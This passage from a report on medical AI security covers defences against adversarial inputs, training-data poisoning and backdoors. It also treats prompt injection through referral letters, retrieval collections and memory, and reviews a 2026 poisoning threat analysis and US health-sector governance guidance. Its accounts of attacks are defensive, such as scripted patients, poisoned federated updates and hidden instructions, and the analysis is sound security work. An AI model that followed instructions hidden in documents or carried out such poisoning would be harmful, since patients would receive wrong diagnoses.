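$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D$ for the distribution of images $x$ and correct labels $y$, and $L$ for the model's error. $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging allowed perturbation, and the developer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the error low under that perturbation. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the model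 on the perturbed images.

If the inner maximum were exact and the error close to zero, no perturbation in $S$ could fool the model. PGD finds a damaging perturbation but cannot show that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at a similar error almost every time, which led them to conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better. The result supports this conjecture but does not prove it, and it covers only gradient-based attacks.

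The attacker is assumed to know everything about the model but to make only changes within $S$. A patch on the camera lens falls outside $S$, and an X-ray redrawn by an image generator may too. Training also requires a larger network and becomes much slower, since a 20-step attack adds 20 gradient computations to each update. In 2017, the best models of Mądry and colleagues kept 89 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks on handwritten digits but only 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

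The medical evidence is more recent and includes the gain against PGD in *SafeMed-R1*, which also tested two other gradient-based attacks. But in *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) still describe adversarial training as a defence that has no provable guarantees and that stronger attacks frequently break.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does provide a proof. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

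$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change that answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lower bound $p_A$ is on the probability of the most common answer, and the upper bound $p_B$ is on that of any other. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.64.

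The proof holds for any model architecture and any attack method, but only for changes that are small when measured over the whole image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image by one grey level out of 255 gives a change of length 0.88, which is outside the radius in the example. The attack of Finlayson and colleagues, which allowed changes of 0.02 per pixel, could reach 4.5 on such an image. The certificate does not guarantee protection against attacks outside the radius, though they may still fail.

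More noise gives a larger radius, up to a point. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the largest achievable radius at about $4\sigma$. But noise also obscures the image, as Cohen and colleagues showed on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. "Certified accuracy" is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated value.

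| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. That may hold for a photograph in which a dog fills much of the frame, but it is less reassuring for a mammogram, where the finding may be a few bright specks.

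Smoothing is also slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certification typically takes tens of thousands of model runs per input. The paper's method replaces most of the sampling with direct calculation, which reduces the computation by a factor of nearly ten, or up to 494 on small devices. A hospital could probably handle that much computation for a few hundred scans a day.

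A smoothed model's confidence can change even when its answer stays correct, which matters to a hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor. Fillioux and colleagues therefore tried to certify calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and bounded the mismatch in each bin under any perturbation of length up to 0.1. The bound is the sum of the mismatch on clean data, a margin for sampling error, and the largest change in confidence that the perturbation could cause.

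Across eight medical image data sets, the bound held in 90 to 99 per cent of bins for the reported models, compared with less than half for two simpler methods. It did worse on three data sets whose training and test images differ, as they might after a change of scanner. On those data sets, it held in only 23 per cent of bins for a standard ResNet-18 network under PGD. The guarantee is also weaker than the word "certify" implies, because the bound's third term is an approximation based on the slope of the confidence function at the original image, and the slope may be steeper nearby.

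### Voting among models trained on separate data

Smoothing certifies an answer against changes to the input. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied a related idea to changes in the training data. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample and use it to assign the sample to one of $k$ partitions. The assignment depends only on the sample itself, so an attacker cannot move other samples around by adding new ones.
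2. Train one model on each partition, with a fixed procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. Run every model on the new input and return the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class with the smaller index number wins.

Each inserted or deleted sample affects one partition and so at most one model. If that model changes its vote from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. Writing $n_c$ for the votes of the winning class $c$, the number of insertions and deletions that the answer is certain to survive is

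$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The term $\mathbb{1}_{c'<c}$ is 1 if the rival class has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a chest X-ray is normal (class 0) or shows pneumonia (class 1), and ties go to the lower-numbered class. A 700–300 vote for normal withstands 200 inserted samples, because a 500–500 tie still goes to normal. The same vote for pneumonia withstands 199. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so these votes withstand only 100 and 99 altered samples, respectively. Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 inserted samples. Withstanding that many would require a vote of at least 750–250 for normal or 751–249 for pneumonia.

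The theorem holds even if the attacker knows the method and chooses the samples freely, as long as their number stays within the limit. It applies to any training set, so a hospital can use it on data that may already contain poison. The hospital then knows that removing up to 200 inserted samples would not have changed the answer, though the answer may still be wrong for ordinary reasons. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. An adversarial patch would violate that condition because it also fools clean models.

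Accuracy falls because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Partitions | Images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
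| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The largest guarantee possible in principle is half the number of partitions, so adding partitions raises it. Here, though, the median guarantee shrank along with the accuracy, because weak models rarely agree by a wide margin. Splitting a medical data set of 10,000 images 1,000 ways would leave ten images for each model, a fifth of what the weakest models in the table had. Many models would be trained without a single example of a rare disease. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, 1,200 partitions kept 95.9 per cent accuracy and certified a median of 448 insertions or deletions, so the effect of adding partitions depends heavily on the difficulty of the task.

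The guarantee also depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn general visual features from all the images and use its own partition only for the labels. With 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi's version of this method reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified its predictions against a median of 392 changed labels. It would suit a hospital that trusts its image archive but not everyone who labels the films. It would not protect against a technician who adds images or draws a trigger on them.

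Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduced the need for so many partitions. The original proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single changed label can reverse a model's vote. They instead calculated how many changes each model could withstand and combined the results. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels certified was up to 26.5 per cent higher with ten partitions than with 1,000 under the original proof. With ten partitions, each model in the medical example would have 1,000 images. However, the main results apply to infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation of the networks that hospitals use.

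*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any method can withstand. Partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit if its models learn from data as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is right, most of the remaining progress will come from models that need fewer examples, rather than from better voting schemes. Pretrained medical image models could help if their pretraining data are clean.

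Researchers have also extended the method beyond images. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts it to networks of linked records, where an attacker might add a false link. For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data, the ratings that teach a model which answers people like. In one setting, the attack succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time against a single small model and 1.49 per cent of the time against 20 models that voted on every word or part of a word. The test used an existing attack that was not designed to defeat voting. Running 20 models also takes roughly 20 times as much computation for each answer.

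Abtahi and colleagues propose that staff review cases on which different vendors' models disagree. Unlike voting among partitions, this method comes with no proof. Nobody has yet validated it.

### Language models that read untrusted text

Prompt injection needs other protections because the attacker adds text that the model is supposed to read. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the clinician's question and the referral letter as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the letter as data and train the model not to follow instructions inside it. This requires few resources and assumes that the attacker controls the letter but not the developer's instructions. The model becomes less likely to follow instructions in the letter, but it still might. In the nearest medical evidence, from Clusmann and colleagues, protective instructions in the prompt helped only one of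 the four models tested.

A stricter design enforces the separation in ordinary software. One model, which has no access to other systems, reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields for drugs, doses and allergies. A second model receives only the form. If the software accepts only values from a fixed list, text hidden in the letter cannot pass a command to the second model. The hidden text can still make the first model leave out the penicillin allergy, so the design protects the hospital's systems better than it protects the summary. The design also loses any information in the letter that has no field on the form.

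Many clinical assistants also search a collection of documents, the retrieval corpus, and add the relevant passages to the prompt. An attacker who can write to the collection can plant false facts or instructions there without changing the model. A hospital can let only named editors add documents, have a second person review each one, and keep signed versions. These controls depend on the editors being honest and careful, and the review delays new guidelines. They work for a library of treatment guidelines but much less well for patient charts, which have to accept letters and messages from outside.

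Some assistants keep a memory of earlier sessions, which an attacker can poison in the same way. *SMSR* (2026) tests a defence that takes a majority vote over several answers. Comparing the answers word for word works badly, because unpoisoned answers vary in phrasing and split the vote, while the poisoned answer can win by being the same each time. In 15 trials, the attack succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time under that rule and 13.3 per cent when the software compared only the verdicts. Over 450 trials, the rate with verdicts was 37.8 per cent, so the smaller test had made the defence look much safer than it was.

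Least privilege for tools limits what a model can do, on the assumption that an injection will sometimes succeed. A summarising model needs to read one patient's chart and save a draft. If the hospital's access controls allow it nothing else, no hidden instruction can make it order a drug or send records to an outside address. This guarantee is as good as the access controls, and it doesn't depend on how the model responds to the text. The restriction is less convenient, because a clinician has to approve each order that the model might otherwise have placed. The model can still write a false summary within these limits, though the knowledge-graph screen of Alber and colleagues may catch some of the false claims.

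### Recovery after poisoning

Rollback replaces a poisoned model or document collection with an earlier version. The hospital needs a version from before the attack, stored where the attacker could not alter it. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, so an archive of the last three versions may contain no clean one. The older model will also lack everything learned since and may perform worse on images from newer scanners.

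Retraining from scratch removes the influence of poisoned samples completely, but only if the developer finds all of them. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1 per cent of the training data, and retraining did not remove the damage even when 80 per cent of the manipulated samples were known. In a set of 100,000 images, that would leave 200 poisoned images unidentified. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes the same problem: the unidentified samples put the trigger back into the new model. A hospital that bought its model usually cannot retrain it and has to rely on the vendor.

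Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen samples from a finished model with a fraction of the computation that retraining needs. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under generous conditions, identifying every poisoned sample and allowing each method up to 10 per cent of the original computing time. None matched retraining across the different kinds of poison, either on CIFAR-10 images or on film reviews with a small language model.

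The partial successes could mislead a hospital. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered a model's accuracy to 69.6 per cent. Continuing to train the model on the remaining clean images raised its accuracy to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent from retraining. The same method typically failed against targeted poison, so a quality committee that looked only at accuracy might declare a model repaired while the attack still worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the method fails because poisoned samples move the model further than clean ones do, and in a direction that training on clean samples hardly affects, but their support for this explanation comes from simpler models.

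Other results are more hopeful. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most involved with the unwanted samples, removed one type of backdoor when only 10 per cent of the poisoned samples were known. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested the original method among their eight, so its success seems to depend on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) likewise finds that unlearning results vary considerably with the type of poisoning and the setting.

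Deletion can even be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds a group of samples that together have almost no effect, then asks the developer to delete some of them. The deleted samples had cancelled out the effect of the others, so without them the model begins to misclassify the attacker's target. A hospital that lets patients withdraw their data from training has to honour deletion requests, so it would need to retest the model after each round of deletions.

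Partition voting reduces the retraining needed for complete deletion, because each sample has influenced only one model. Removing 100 known samples from an ensemble of 1,000 small models requires retraining at most 100 of them. If the hospital suspects a technician but does not know which of her films are false, it can use the provenance records to remove everything she contributed. But if she contributed thousands of films, they will be spread over nearly all the partitions, and the hospital will have to retrain almost the whole ensemble.

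## The 2026 proposal by Abtahi and colleagues

Several of the protections above reappear in the defence plan that Abtahi and colleagues published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026. They used 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attacks on health care AI, and chose defences against each. They ran no attacks themselves. They believe theirs is the first systematic analysis of data poisoning specific to health care, although *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (2024) had already surveyed the security of health care AI more broadly.

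### Eight hypothetical attacks

In five of the eight scenarios, the attacker is an insider with routine access to data. The time to detection and the confidence rating are the researchers' own estimates.

| Target | What the attacker poisons | Amount of poison | Time to detection | Confidence | Primary defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Images added for retraining | 250–300 of 1 million images | 6–12 months | Medium | Input validation, spectral signatures |
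| Clinical language model | Feedback used for fine-tuning | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 examples | 6–12 months | Medium | Audit of the fine-tuning data |
| Operating-room scheduler | Feedback on its schedules | Not stated | 3–6 months | Medium | Audit of the score it learns to maximise |
| Federated pathology model | One hospital's model updates | 1 of 20–50 hospitals | Over 1 year | Medium | Byzantine-robust aggregation |
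| Models trained on an AI scribe's notes | Patient visits | 200–500 fake patients | Over 1 year, or never | Low | Analysis of patterns over time |
| Organ allocation | Past allocation records | 500–1,000 of over 100,000 records | 3–5 years | Low | Provenance of past records |
| Triage in a crisis | Records of earlier crises | 300–500 records | Over 1 year | Low | Human override |
| Vendor's pretrained model | Pretraining data | 1,000–2,000 samples | Over 1 year | Medium | Model provenance |

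Abtahi and colleagues reserve "high" confidence for scenarios that health care studies directly support, and none of their eight scenarios qualifies. They still give organ allocation and crisis triage critical priority, so their priorities seem to depend more on how much harm an attack would do than on how likely it is. In the language-model scenario, poisoned samples make up between 2 and 20 per cent of the fine-tuning data, so the scenario doesn't depend on the disputed claim that a few hundred samples are enough regardless of the data set's size.

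The paper's table lists attack success rates of 60 to 95 per cent, but the evidence is less clinical than the row labels suggest. The row for "clinical documentation and diagnosis" reports tests on standard language data sets, and the row for "clinical decision support" reports experiments with synthetic feedback. The radiology and pathology row rests mostly on CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, with some medical images. The main reference for vision transformers is a 2018 paper, which predates the introduction of this type of image model in 2020.

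The explanation of why the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data is also incomplete. If a model passes over its training data three to five times, 250 poisoned images give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor. But a larger clean data set also increases clean exposures, which can counteract the poison unless it depends on an artificial trigger.

The detection times are not based on measurements, as Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, the preprint of the same work. The published version attributes the times to expert judgement and warns against reading them as empirical findings, but its summary lists them among the empirical findings. The range also changes from "commonly" 6 to 12 months in the abstract to "often" 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusions.

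### One compromised hospital in a pathology network

In the federated scenario, 20 to 50 hospitals jointly train a classifier that reads tissue samples. An attacker takes over one hospital's part of the system and tampers with the updates it sends after local training. The shared model then misclassifies certain rare cancers at every hospital that uses it, including hospitals whose own data and computers are sound.

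The server uses Byzantine-robust aggregation, but the attacker keeps each update within the range that honest hospitals produce. Common fine-tuning methods make this easier because they change less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters, leaving few places where an update could look odd. When someone eventually notices the missed cancers, the cause is hard to trace because the hospitals cannot inspect one another's data and privacy protections limit how much anyone can see of individual updates. An investigator would have to analyse the model's parameters forensically, which Abtahi and colleagues say current health care networks do not do.

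They name robust aggregation as the primary defence against this attack, even though it fails in their own description of the attack. The two statements are compatible if "primary" means only that aggregation limits how far each round of training can move the model. The secondary defence, looking for anomalous updates, has the same weakness because the attacker has made the updates look normal.

The paper applies this worry to the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data across 27 member states. Abtahi and colleagues describe it as a federated system covering about 450 million patients, and imagine three to five compromised states poisoning shared models. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi and colleagues want those rules to require robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification of vendors.

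### Patients with scripted histories

In the scribe scenario, recruits recite a false cardiac history while an AI scribe takes notes. The attack requires neither an insider nor a compromised computer. The recruits all belong to a chosen demographic group and visit clinics across one health system, where they play down their symptoms and repeat the same set phrases. They presumably have healthy hearts, so their records would link these symptoms in this group to a harmless outcome.

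The health system later retrains its models on the accumulated records. The false visits make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data, but they can affect every model trained on those records, including diagnostic assistants and resource allocation systems. If the scribe also retrains on its own notes, it may learn the pattern and reinforce it. A real patient from the group who plays down his chest pain could then receive a lower urgency rating than he needs.

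Ordinary fraud checks would probably find nothing, because the visits took place and the bills are accurate. Abtahi and colleagues add that anti-discrimination law and medical ethics restrict a clinic's freedom to flag or refuse "suspicious" patients. They estimate the cost at US$100 to US$400 per recruit, or US$20,000 to US$200,000 in total. They suggest insurers, drug companies, rival health systems and ideological groups as possible attackers.

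That estimate covers recruitment but not the risk of exposure. Hundreds of people would have to keep the scheme secret for more than a year, and any one of them could expose it. An employee who can write in the charts could enter similar histories without paying anyone. The insider attacks therefore look considerably more likely.

### Privacy law and the search for a pattern

Each scripted visit looks ordinary on its own, so a hospital can find the scheme only by comparing patients. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law requires the hospital to have a legal basis for comparing identifiable records, but that the hospital can get the evidence for that basis only by comparing them. In the United States, the obstacle they have in mind is HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations use and disclose patient data and is separate from the Security Rule. In the EU, they point to the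 GDPR's special protection for medical data, its limits on reusing data for a new purpose, and its restrictions on automated decisions about individuals.

The preprint said that the laws "prohibit" such analysis without consent or legal cause. The published paper says "restrict" instead, and acknowledges that HIPAA and the GDPR both allow processing for purposes that could include security. It describes the remaining obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to write a monitoring protocol, document its legitimate interest and ensure that its search for anomalies does not discriminate.

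This concession removes most of the paradox, because a hospital with lawful routine monitoring does not need evidence of an attack before it looks for one. To support their remaining claim, that most institutions avoid such analysis out of caution, Abtahi and colleagues cite one 2019 article on privacy and medical big data. They also say that their reading of the law is not legal advice.

The hospital can reduce the conflict further by leaving a suspicious note out of the training data and treating the patient as usual. This involves no decision about the patient's care, so the rules on automated decisions and on refusing treatment seem less of an obstacle. Some of the search could also run on de-identified notes, because finding the same unusual phrase in 200 histories does not require the patients' names.

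### MEDLEY

The paper's most fully developed detection method is MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), which runs several models on the same case and shows clinicians where they disagree. It began as a way to expose bias. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) argued that averaging the models' answers hides useful minority opinions. Their prototype sent 12 invented cases to more than 30 language models and grouped the diagnoses by how many models gave them. Agreement on the leading diagnosis ranged from 48 to 95 per cent.

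Agreement among the models did not always mean that they had found the disease. For the case labelled Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder of copper metabolism, the results table gives post-traumatic stress disorder as the primary diagnosis, with 90 per cent agreement. Either the table is wrong or nearly all the models missed the disease.

To detect poisoning in radiology, Abtahi and colleagues would compare the current model with its two previous versions and with other vendors' models. The hospital would first measure how often the models disagree in normal operation. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since even expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5 per cent of cases. Staff would then watch for disagreements that increase in one patient group, cluster suddenly in time, or concentrate around one type of decision.

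They interpret the results with two rules. If one vendor's model disagrees with the others, that model may have been attacked. If the models agree with one another but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed. The scribe attack would defeat the second rule. If all of a hospital's models learn from the same poisoned records, they will shift together, and staff will mistake the shift for medical progress. In the preprint, they warned that MEDLEY would miss poisoning shared by every model, for instance where vendors use the same training data, but the published version omits this warning.

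Small numbers also make the poisoning hard to detect. Suppose a hospital takes 300 chest films a month from the targeted group, its models normally disagree on 4 per cent of them, and three of the films show an early cancer. An ordinary month has 12 disagreements, give or take three or four. If the poisoned model misses all three cancers and the other models catch them, the count rises to about 15, which could easily be chance. After a year, when the poisoned model would have missed 36 cancers, the total would be about 180 instead of 144, an excess of three standard deviations.

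A radiologist who read every disputed film, about 15 extra readings a month in this example, could find those cancers in the first month without suspecting an attack. The paper is inconsistent about whether clinicians should do this. It says that the system sends disputed cases to them, but it also proposes to save them work by teaching them to recognise patterns "rather than investigating individual disagreements". That would give up the review of individual cases, which may be MEDLEY's main benefit.

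Abtahi and colleagues label every MEDLEY configuration unvalidated, and they leave the computing requirements, the number of alerts and the rate of false alarms to future research.

### The wider defence plan

MEDLEY is part of a four-layer plan: monitoring, active technical defences, governance, and model design. The technical defences include adversarial training, for which the paper cites Mądry and colleagues. Their method protects against altered inputs, so its value against poisoned training data is doubtful.

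The design layer includes differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. A method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ records the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a single record can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but for 250 records the limit is $e^{250}$, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the combined factor at 2.7 would require $\varepsilon = 0.004$, and probably more noise than a useful diagnostic model could tolerate. (An attack may still fail where the guarantee runs out.)

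Abtahi and colleagues also favour models with outputs that software can check against medical knowledge. Their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic program that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. If a poisoned model placed a landmark where no face could have one, a simple rule would detect the error. Such checks would miss a landmark displaced by a plausible two millimetres. They would also miss a false report of a normal chest X-ray, because normal X-rays are common.

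Under governance, they ask regulators to require adversarial testing before a product reaches the market, continuous monitoring for signs of poisoning, and reporting of suspected attacks. They say that the EU's AI Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing, but they cite a European Parliament web article from 2023, before the Act became law. Ten days after the paper appeared, Abtahi described the Act more favourably in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), saying that it contains requirements directly relevant to poisoning but will not solve the problem on its own.

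Abtahi and colleagues recommend that hospitals hold recurring staff training and exercises in which a security team simulates data poisoning. They also warn against assuming that a model built in-house is safer. The same insiders contribute its data, the hospital usually has fewer security specialists than a large vendor, and the model often starts from someone else's pretrained network.

### What the contributing hospital can see

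Abtahi and colleagues say little about checks at the hospital where poisoned data enters. In one of their examples, 50 hospitals pool a million images, and one hospital's 20,000 include 250 poisoned ones. In the published version, they describe these as 0.025 per cent of the pooled data and "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection". The preprint also gave their share of that hospital's images, 1.25 per cent.

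With some tests, the hospital is far more likely than the pool's managers to notice tampered labels. Suppose that 10 per cent of films usually show pneumonia and that an insider relabels 250 of these pneumonia films as normal. At her hospital, the number of pneumonia labels falls from an expected 2,000 to 1,750, a drop of almost six times the standard deviation from chance alone. In the pooled data it falls from 100,000 to 99,750, a drop of less than one standard deviation. Real figures also vary with the season and the mix of patients, so the hospital would need to compare periods that are similar in both.

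Local checking helps less with random spot checks. Drawing 200 films from each of 50 hospitals takes as much work as drawing 10,000 from the pool, and either sample would contain two or three poisoned films on average. The local sample does show that the poisoned films all came from one hospital, where the audit log may show who entered them.

Counting labels will not expose an insider who adds a trigger without changing the overall mix of labels, and a compromised hospital can falsify its own checks. An attacker could also stay below every hospital's threshold by spreading the 250 images across all 50 hospitals, five at each, but would then need access to all 50 instead of one.

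## The US health sector's guide to AI cyber governance

Each hospital needs someone with the authority and time to check labels and contributors. In the United States, advice on organising this work comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), a coalition of private health care organisations that advises the government on threats to the sector. Its Cybersecurity Working Group has almost 500 members, according to the HSCC press release *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). They include hospitals, insurers, device makers and software companies. The group's guidance is free and voluntary.

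### From nine concerns to an implementation guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's white paper *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning (HIC-AIM)* (2023) lists nine concerns about AI. Most are management problems, such as unclear performance goals and undefined accountability. The eighth is "adversarial data input poisoning", and the ninth covers attacks that copy a model or reveal its training data. The council names hostile states, competitors and malicious insiders as possible poisoners. In its example, an attacker adds images of tumours to the training images for a negative cancer diagnosis, and the model then reports no cancer when given an image of a tumour.

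The council's advice on poisoning was thin. It recommended filtering outliers, signing training data, comparing a model's results with expected ones, and retraining periodically. It conceded that a smart attacker can trick an anomaly detector. Periodic retraining helps against drift, but it also gives anyone who keeps supplying false records another chance to corrupt the model. The only law cited on poisoning is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that does not help protect a training set.

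The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) explains that an AI task group of 115 organisations began more detailed work in October 2024. One of the task group's five subgroups produced the council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), published in April, which covers AI that hospitals buy. Another produced the council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), published on 1 June, which covers a hospital's whole AI programme. The council wants hospitals to use the two guides together.

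The June guide had ten main authors. Its three leaders came from Google, the hospital system McLaren Health, and Censinet, which sells risk-management software to health care organisations. The other seven included employees of the device makers BD and Philips, and someone from Columbia Memorial Hospital. Only two of the ten worked for hospitals or hospital systems. The April guide had 18 main authors from a broader mix of organisations, including insurers and more hospitals.

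Vendors know what a supplier can deliver, but they also benefit from terms that are easy to meet. Sellers of risk assessments have the opposite interest. The June guide includes many expectations for vendors, such as independent test reports and notice of changes to their own suppliers. But it allows them to withhold details of fine-tuning data as proprietary, so the hospital must decide how detailed a summary it will accept. The text does not show who wanted that exception.

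### What "must" and "should" mean

In the June guide, "must" marks a baseline requirement, "should" a strong recommendation and "may" an optional extra. A "must" is binding only once an organisation makes it an enforceable internal rule, and the council asks organisations that adopt the guide to do this for every "must".

The guide's wording is inconsistent. It uses "governance mandates" for digital signatures on models, "shall" in a policy template, and a plain instruction for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). The table shows the wording for the measures most relevant to adversarial attacks and poisoning. Some of these measures apply only to systems in the top two of the four risk tiers (Low, Medium, High and Critical).

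| Measure | Wording | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Verify training data and look for anomalies in it | Must | Language models |
| Keep instructions separate from data | Must | Language models |
| Identify, test and approve each model version | Must | All systems |
| Hash and sign models before deployment | "Mandates" | All systems |
| Penetration testing with AI-specific attacks | Plain instruction | High and Critical |
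| AI red teaming | Should | High and Critical |
| AI bill of materials | Should | High and Critical |
| Deadlines for vendors to report incidents | Should | Vendor contracts |
| Revalidate the model after an incident | Must | All systems |

The first two requirements come from the council's discussion of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common security weaknesses in language models. Organisations "should" compare their controls with the list, and under the entry on poisoning, those controls "must" include checks on training data. Because the comparison itself is only recommended, a strict reader could treat the checks as a recommendation too. For image classifiers, the closest requirement is a general one on data quality, under which automated profiling and human review "must" identify anomalies.

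### What the guide adds to an existing programme

Most hospitals already keep a list of their servers and software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council extends this list to every AI system, including tools that staff use without permission and AI features inside other products. The council reports in its April guide that many organisations find devices that gained AI through a firmware update, or record systems that switched on AI functions, without anyone assessing the risk.

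For each deployed model, the hospital should record the version, the age of the training data and the software the model depends on. If the hospital learns in September that its archive was poisoned with false labels in March, it can use this record to find the models trained on data from that period.

The council also recommends keeping the weights, configuration and prompts of every deployed version, so that investigators can reconstruct how a model behaved at any point. Hospitals should keep the training data of clinical models at least until the deadline for malpractice claims has passed, or longer if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it. Keeping data that long would help with attacks that go unnoticed for a year or more.

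Besides checking signatures, a hospital should verify the hashes and origin of open-source models from public repositories. The council warns that these models may contain backdoors, which a matching hash does not rule out.

For High and Critical systems, the council wants independent penetration tests that include AI-specific attacks such as prompt injection and model inversion. It also recommends AI red teaming, which is authorised testing in which people or tools try to make an AI system misbehave. Red teams should work before the first deployment, after every material update and at least once a year. They should try seven things:

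- fooling the model with altered inputs
- injecting instructions
- bypassing its safety controls
- extracting patient data
- provoking harmful clinical recommendations
- reconstructing features of the training data
- gaining access to other systems

None of the seven items on the list involves trying to poison the training data or looking for a backdoor. A red team could complete the list and report favourably without examining how records enter the training set. The council says hospitals should rate the findings by risk and track the repairs, but it sets no attack success rate at which a system would fail.

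An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI product. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that vendors supply one for High and Critical systems. It should include the name and version of any foundation model (the large general-purpose model a product may run on), the sources of the fine-tuning data, the software libraries, the hosting service and the known limitations. If a foundation model turns out to have a backdoor, a hospital can then check which of its products use that model. But vendors need not include who labelled the fine-tuning data or whether anyone checked it for poisoning.

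The guide's advice on federated learning concentrates on privacy. Since the updates that hospitals exchange can reveal patient data, the council asks for differential privacy or secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates from the server. The guide doesn't discuss participants who send poisoned updates. Secure aggregation makes such poisoning harder to stop, because it rules out defences such as taking the median of the updates. The council also requires each hospital to test the shared model on its own patients, which could expose poisoning that affects many of them but would probably miss poisoning that only a rare trigger activates.

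### Vendor contracts

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that contracts require vendors to report breaches of customer data within 72 hours. For a compromised model or a poisoning event, it asks for notice "without unreasonable delay" and applies the 72-hour limit only where the law or the contract requires notice. A hospital that wants to know about poisoning therefore has to name it in the contract.

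The guide also does not specify when the 72 hours begin. A vendor might first notice an odd pattern of errors, suspect poisoning a month later and confirm it after another three months. If the period starts at confirmation, the hospital could use the model for four months without a warning. A contract could avoid this by requiring the vendor to report a reasonable suspicion of poisoning.

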